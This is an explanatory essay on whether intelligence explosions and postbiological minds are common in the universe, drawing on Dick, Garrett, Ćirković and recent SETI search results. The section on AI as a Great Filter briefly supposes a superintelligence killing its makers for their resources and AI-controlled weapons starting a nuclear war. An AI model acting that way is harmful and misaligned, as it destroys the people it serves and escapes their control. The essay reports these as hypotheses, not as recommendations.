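| **Made** | Engineered organisms | Today's AI |

The silicon species probably doesn't exist, since chemists have found no plausible liquid in which silicon could replace carbon. But imagining it can show whether a singularity depends on where a mind came from, what it is made of, or neither.

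### A species that rewrites its own minds

Suppose natural selection on another planet has produced creatures that think with silicon compounds. They have parents and childhoods, and for most of their history they understand their own minds no better than people understand their brains. Then their scientists learn to read and change the structure of a living adult's mind. The first improvement takes 50 years to find. It makes them better at finding the next, which takes 40 years, and the third takes 32. If each improvement continued to take four-fifths as long as the one before, infinitely many improvements would fit into 250 years.

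This would be an intelligence explosion, and it would end the creatures' way of life as surely as a runaway increase in machine intelligence would, even though they would not have built a computer or any mind separate from their own.

Silicon is not essential to a singularity either. If these creatures could improve their minds only by breeding cleverer children, each round of improvement would take a generation, as it does with embryo selection in humans. A carbon-based species whose adults could safely edit their own brains would advance much faster. The speed of improvement depends on how quickly someone can change a mind, test the result and pass it on. Computer programs are well suited to all three steps, but other kinds of mind might be too.

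The rewritten minds could reasonably be called artificial, since deliberate redesign is a kind of making. Each revision moves the species from the top row of the table towards the bottom one, and eventually little that evolved may remain. But if every deliberately improved mind is artificial, then every intelligence explosion involves artificial intelligence by definition, even one among people with edited genes. The claim that a singularity requires AI would then be much less interesting, because it would imply nothing about computers.

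*A World of Views* (2014) avoids the problem by replacing "singularity" with "intelligence escaping the constraints of biology", a gradual process in which technology comes to shape living things more than natural evolution does. The silicon species would fit that description, but it would not be *postbiological*, which usually refers to intelligence that descends from biological beings but no longer runs on their biology.

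The thought experiment shows that the idea of a singularity without AI is not contradictory. But imagining such a singularity is no evidence that one has ever happened or of how common they are. Even if the silicon species existed, its engineers might find it easier to build a separate machine than to operate on themselves. Every real singularity could therefore come from AI, even though the definition of a singularity does not require it.

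### Dick's postbiological universe

Steven Dick, an astronomer and former chief historian of NASA, thinks most intelligence in the universe may already be artificial. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003), he calls this a postbiological universe and gives three reasons to expect one.

The first is that other civilisations could be billions of years old. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took about five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, the first intelligent beings could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our galaxy, the first could have appeared four or five billion years ago.

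Dick also thinks that a technological civilisation could last a long time. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so the evidence supports a minimum of only about 100 years. But he thinks it is too pessimistic to assume that even a nuclear war would end civilisation completely, and a civilisation that had spread into space might survive for billions of years.

His last reason is that culture changes much faster than biology. The size and structure of the human brain have not changed in 100,000 years, while people have gone from stone tools to computers. Dick thinks the main force behind cultural change is the effort to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence. He calls this the *Intelligence Principle* and concludes that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that chose not to improve its intelligence would risk losing out to one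 that did. He expects genetic engineering to improve intelligence up to the limits of the brain's structure, and AI to go further.

This gives him a rough timetable. A technological civilisation is biological for its first 100 years or so. Between 100 and 1,000 years, it may be a mixture of machines, altered bodies and people who combine the two. After 1,000 years, it is almost certainly postbiological.

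The Intelligence Principle is the weakest part of the argument. Dick admits that there is no accepted theory of how culture evolves, even on Earth, and that moral objections to replacing one's own species could be strong. He answers that these objections may fade over centuries. This is plausible where many societies compete, because only one has to go ahead. A species with a single stable government, or with little rivalry between its members, might hold back much longer.

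### Shostak, Davies and Schneider

The astronomer Seth Shostak reaches a similar conclusion from the history of radio. People began using radio around 1900 and were trying to build thinking machines within about half a century. If other species follow a similar course, each can send radio signals for only a short period before it builds its machine successors, and any signal we pick up was probably sent after that period. Shostak therefore suggests searching places with plenty of energy and raw material, as well as planets like Earth. Dick and Lupisella (2009), in *Cosmos and Culture*, summarise his optimistic view that intelligent species pass through a short period when they could destroy themselves, but that those that spread into space can last a very long time.

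The physicist Paul Davies considers life and mind fundamental to the history of the universe, which suggests that both could be common. But in his 2010 book *The Eerie Silence*, he describes biological intelligence as a passing phase that leads to machines.

The philosopher Susan Schneider bases her argument on both the short radio phase and the great age of possible civilisations. Her version leaves more room for intelligence amplification, because she thinks aliens might replace parts of their own brains until little biology remained. She also warns that the resulting beings might not be conscious, in which case a universe full of superintelligence could contain very few beings that feel anything.

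### How many civilisations would still be biological

Suppose that every technological civilisation spends 1,000 years in a biological phase and then a million years in a postbiological one. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate, only about one in a thousand of the civilisations we might meet at any time would be biological. For the same reason, a visitor to Earth would meet far more adults than newborn babies. Dick assumes that the postbiological phase lasts a billion years and calculates that one in a million would be biological.

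*SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of research on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), describes a related argument by David Kipping and colleagues. They found that the first species we contact will probably have had technology for far longer than humans, even if most technological species die out early. The few that survive last so much longer that we are more likely to contact one of them.

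The figure of one in a thousand depends on several assumptions:

- Civilisations have been appearing at a steady rate for at least a million years.
- All of them survive their biological phase.
- All of them then leave biology behind permanently.
- Both kinds are equally easy to find.

Relaxing some of these assumptions gives very different results:

| Change to the assumptions | Share of civilisations we meet that are biological |
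|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 99 in 100 die out after 1,000 years | 9% |
| One in ten stays biological throughout | 10% |
| Postbiological civilisations are 1,000 times harder to find | 50% |

Even if 99% of civilisations died out at the end of their biological phase, most of those we met would still be postbiological. How easy civilisations are to find matters more than how many die out, and Dick gives reasons to think that postbiological ones would be hard to find. They would not need planets, and he expects them to be more interested in receiving signals from beings like us than in sending any. The first civilisation we detect could therefore be biological even if very few civilisations are.

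### One unfinished case

All of these arguments generalise from Earth, where the supposed transition has not yet happened. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) objects that the postbiological hypothesis presumes that culture must lead to non-biological minds. Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) question an earlier step, asking whether evolution on other planets would produce results comparable with those on Earth. An intelligent species that lived in an ocean might never discover fire or smelt metal, and so might never build a computer.

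The systems theorist John Smart takes the opposite view. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart (2009) suggests that some features of evolution are as predictable as the stages of an embryo's growth, and that postbiological intelligence may be one of them. Eyes have evolved many times in separate lineages, which gives some support to the idea that evolution has predictable outcomes. But advanced technology has appeared only once on Earth, so we have no similar evidence that it is a common result.

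The rapid progress of AI since 2003 makes Dick's forecast for Earth more plausible than it was when he wrote, but Earth is still the only planet where we can test it.

*Expanding World Views* (2021) suggests that biological intelligence may always remain coupled with machine intelligence, as it is on Earth today. In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions whether a postbiological phase would be the last one. He argues that in many scenarios technology would eventually merge back into the living world, until nobody could tell the products of culture from the natural environment. Although he presents this as speculation, it is a useful challenge to the million-year phase in the calculation, because a civilisation that has changed so much once could do so again.

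### AI as a filter

Perhaps few civilisations last long enough to become postbiological. Robin Hanson introduced the term *Great Filter* for whatever stops lifeless matter from regularly developing into civilisations that spread through space. The obstacle could come early, such as the origin of life, or late, such as a tendency of civilisations to destroy themselves.

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is a late filter, because it develops much faster than the ability to settle other planets. A civilisation would therefore face superintelligence while all its members still lived on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers for the resources they used. Garrett estimates that civilisations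 typically last only 100 to 200 years after they become able to communicate by radio.

Garrett estimates how many civilisations would exist at once using the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the fraction that produce a technological civilisation and by the number of years such a civilisation can communicate. Garrett assumes that 0.1 suitable planets form in the galaxy each year and, optimistically, that a tenth of them produce such a civilisation. The number of civilisations is then 0.01 times their lifetime in years, so lifetimes of 100 to 200 years would give only one or two in the galaxy, which would explain why we haven't heard from any.

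But the silence can be explained equally well without AI. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest that the fraction of suitable planets that produce a technological civilisation is many orders of magnitude smaller than 0.1. If the fraction were one in a million and each civilisation lasted a million years, the galaxy would contain 0.1 civilisations on average, so the sky would usually be silent even if AI were perfectly safe.

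A superintelligence that killed its makers would also still exist afterwards. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. AI can explain the silence only if the machines perish too, perhaps in the same war, or do nothing we can detect. If they survived, the result would be Dick's postbiological universe.

A year later, Garrett (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Blink and you'll miss it*, in which civilisations survive but quickly become undetectable. Garrett assumes that we can detect a technology from the time it reaches a certain level until it has improved a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings. If technology doubles in ability every 25 years, we could detect it for about 500 years. If it doubles every year, as might happen after an intelligence explosion, we could detect it for only about 20 years.

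Radio on Earth gives Garrett some support, since billions of weak devices have replaced a few powerful broadcasting aerials. But a civilisation may leave old equipment running, and one that uses a lot of energy must give off heat however advanced it is. Garrett acknowledges that long-lived beacons would extend the detectable period, and he recommends looking for waste heat. He has now explained the same silence in two ways, by civilisations dying young and by civilisations that may live for aeons, so we cannot tell from the silence alone which explanation is right.

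### Why machines make the silence more puzzling

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked where everybody was. If civilisations are common and some are billions of years older than ours, they have had plenty of time to reach us. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) sets out several versions of this puzzle, as distinguished by Ćirković. One is only about why there are no aliens on Earth, another is about why there are none in the Solar System, and the strongest is about why we detect no trace of them anywhere in the observable universe.

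Machines make the puzzle harder to solve, because they don't need food, air or company on the way. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates the energy needed to send a ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light:

½ × 10 kg × (3,000,000 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

This is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station produces in half a day. The probe could cross the 100,000 light-years of the galaxy's disc in ten million years, or about 0.1% of the galaxy's age. The energy figure leaves out losses during launch and the problem of slowing the probe down, but a civilisation with millions of years to spare would not need to be efficient.

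Ivliev concludes that an old, stable civilisation with self-sustaining robotic industry has probably never arisen within reach of us. If one had, it would have had good reasons to send probes, if only to preserve its knowledge in more than one place. According to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergei Popov disagrees because he thinks that civilisations will leave more and more decisions to AI, and that a rational AI may see little point in expansion that people want mainly for prestige or romance.

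Ćirković also doubts that postbiological beings would necessarily expand. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he argues that we cannot assume they would define success as leaving more descendants, an idea that comes from biological evolution. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, he and Robert Bradbury suggest that civilisations devoted to computing would move to the outer galaxy, where it is colder. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so they could compute more there with the same energy.

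These are reasonable accounts of what some civilisations might do, but to explain a complete absence of visitors, they have to apply to nearly all civilisations. If there were 1,000 old civilisations in the galaxy and 999 stayed at home, the remaining one could still send probes everywhere.

### What the searches rule out

Most searches look for narrowband radio signals, which concentrate their power in a tiny range of frequencies and have no known natural source. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports on searches of more than 70,000 stars. Margot's team found about 100 million candidate signals and traced all of them to human technology. He concludes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that the searches could have detected.

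The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if the rest of it resembled the part Margot searched, this limit would still allow about six million transmitters. The limit also holds only if every transmitter points at Earth all the time and uses the frequencies his team searched. If each pointed at us only 1% of the time, the limit would allow 100 times as many.

The transmitters would also have to be very powerful. The strongest on Earth was the radar of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which could focus its signal into a narrow beam. Margot's team could detect such a radar up to 415 light-years away, less than half a percent of the galaxy's width. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) gives a range of 32 to 79 light-years for another current search.

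Advanced civilisations might not use narrowband signals, since much of our own technology now spreads its power over many frequencies. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for wideband signals from stars within about 326 light-years. He found 51 close matches in position between stars and radio sources. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the other source turned out not to be at the star's position.

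Croft could rule out a steady signal from a typical star only if it was stronger than about 400 million watts per hertz of bandwidth. Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz, a million times less. Croft also cites Garrett's estimate of 400,000 watts per hertz for a civilisation that uses energy on the scale of a whole planet, which would still be a thousand times too faint to detect. The search could therefore have missed a civilisation far larger than ours around nearly every star he examined.

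Searches for probes have covered even less. In June, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* that astronomers had detected no artificial signals from a comet that came from outside the Solar System. The result covers only one object, and the astronomers would have missed a probe that sent no signals while they were listening.

The searches also provide almost no evidence about minds that don't build transmitters. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) points out that SETI researchers have defined intelligence as the capacity to engineer technology that astronomers can detect. By that standard, humans became intelligent only in the last century or so. A species a few light-years away that rewrote its own minds but didn't use radio could go through a singularity without our knowing.

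A very advanced civilisation would not necessarily want to talk to us either. In a passage quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Carl Sagan compares humans to people in a remote valley who communicate by drum, unaware of the radio traffic passing over and through them.

The silence is evidence against the idea that singularities are common and usually lead to conspicuous expansion. If thousands of civilisations had gone through one and begun harnessing the energy of whole galaxies, astronomers should have seen the waste heat, and they have found no convincing case. This doesn't refute Dick's argument, which is about what kind of intelligence is most common, not how much there is. But there may be no other intelligence for his argument to apply to. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that scientists know so little about how easily life and intelligence arise that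 we could well be alone in the observable universe.

If we are alone because life rarely begins, the lack of signs of other civilizations is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Nick Bostrom has said that he hopes space probes find no life on Mars, because simple organisms that had arisen there independently would suggest that life begins easily. It would then be more likely that whatever stops life from producing civilizations we can detect is still ahead of us.
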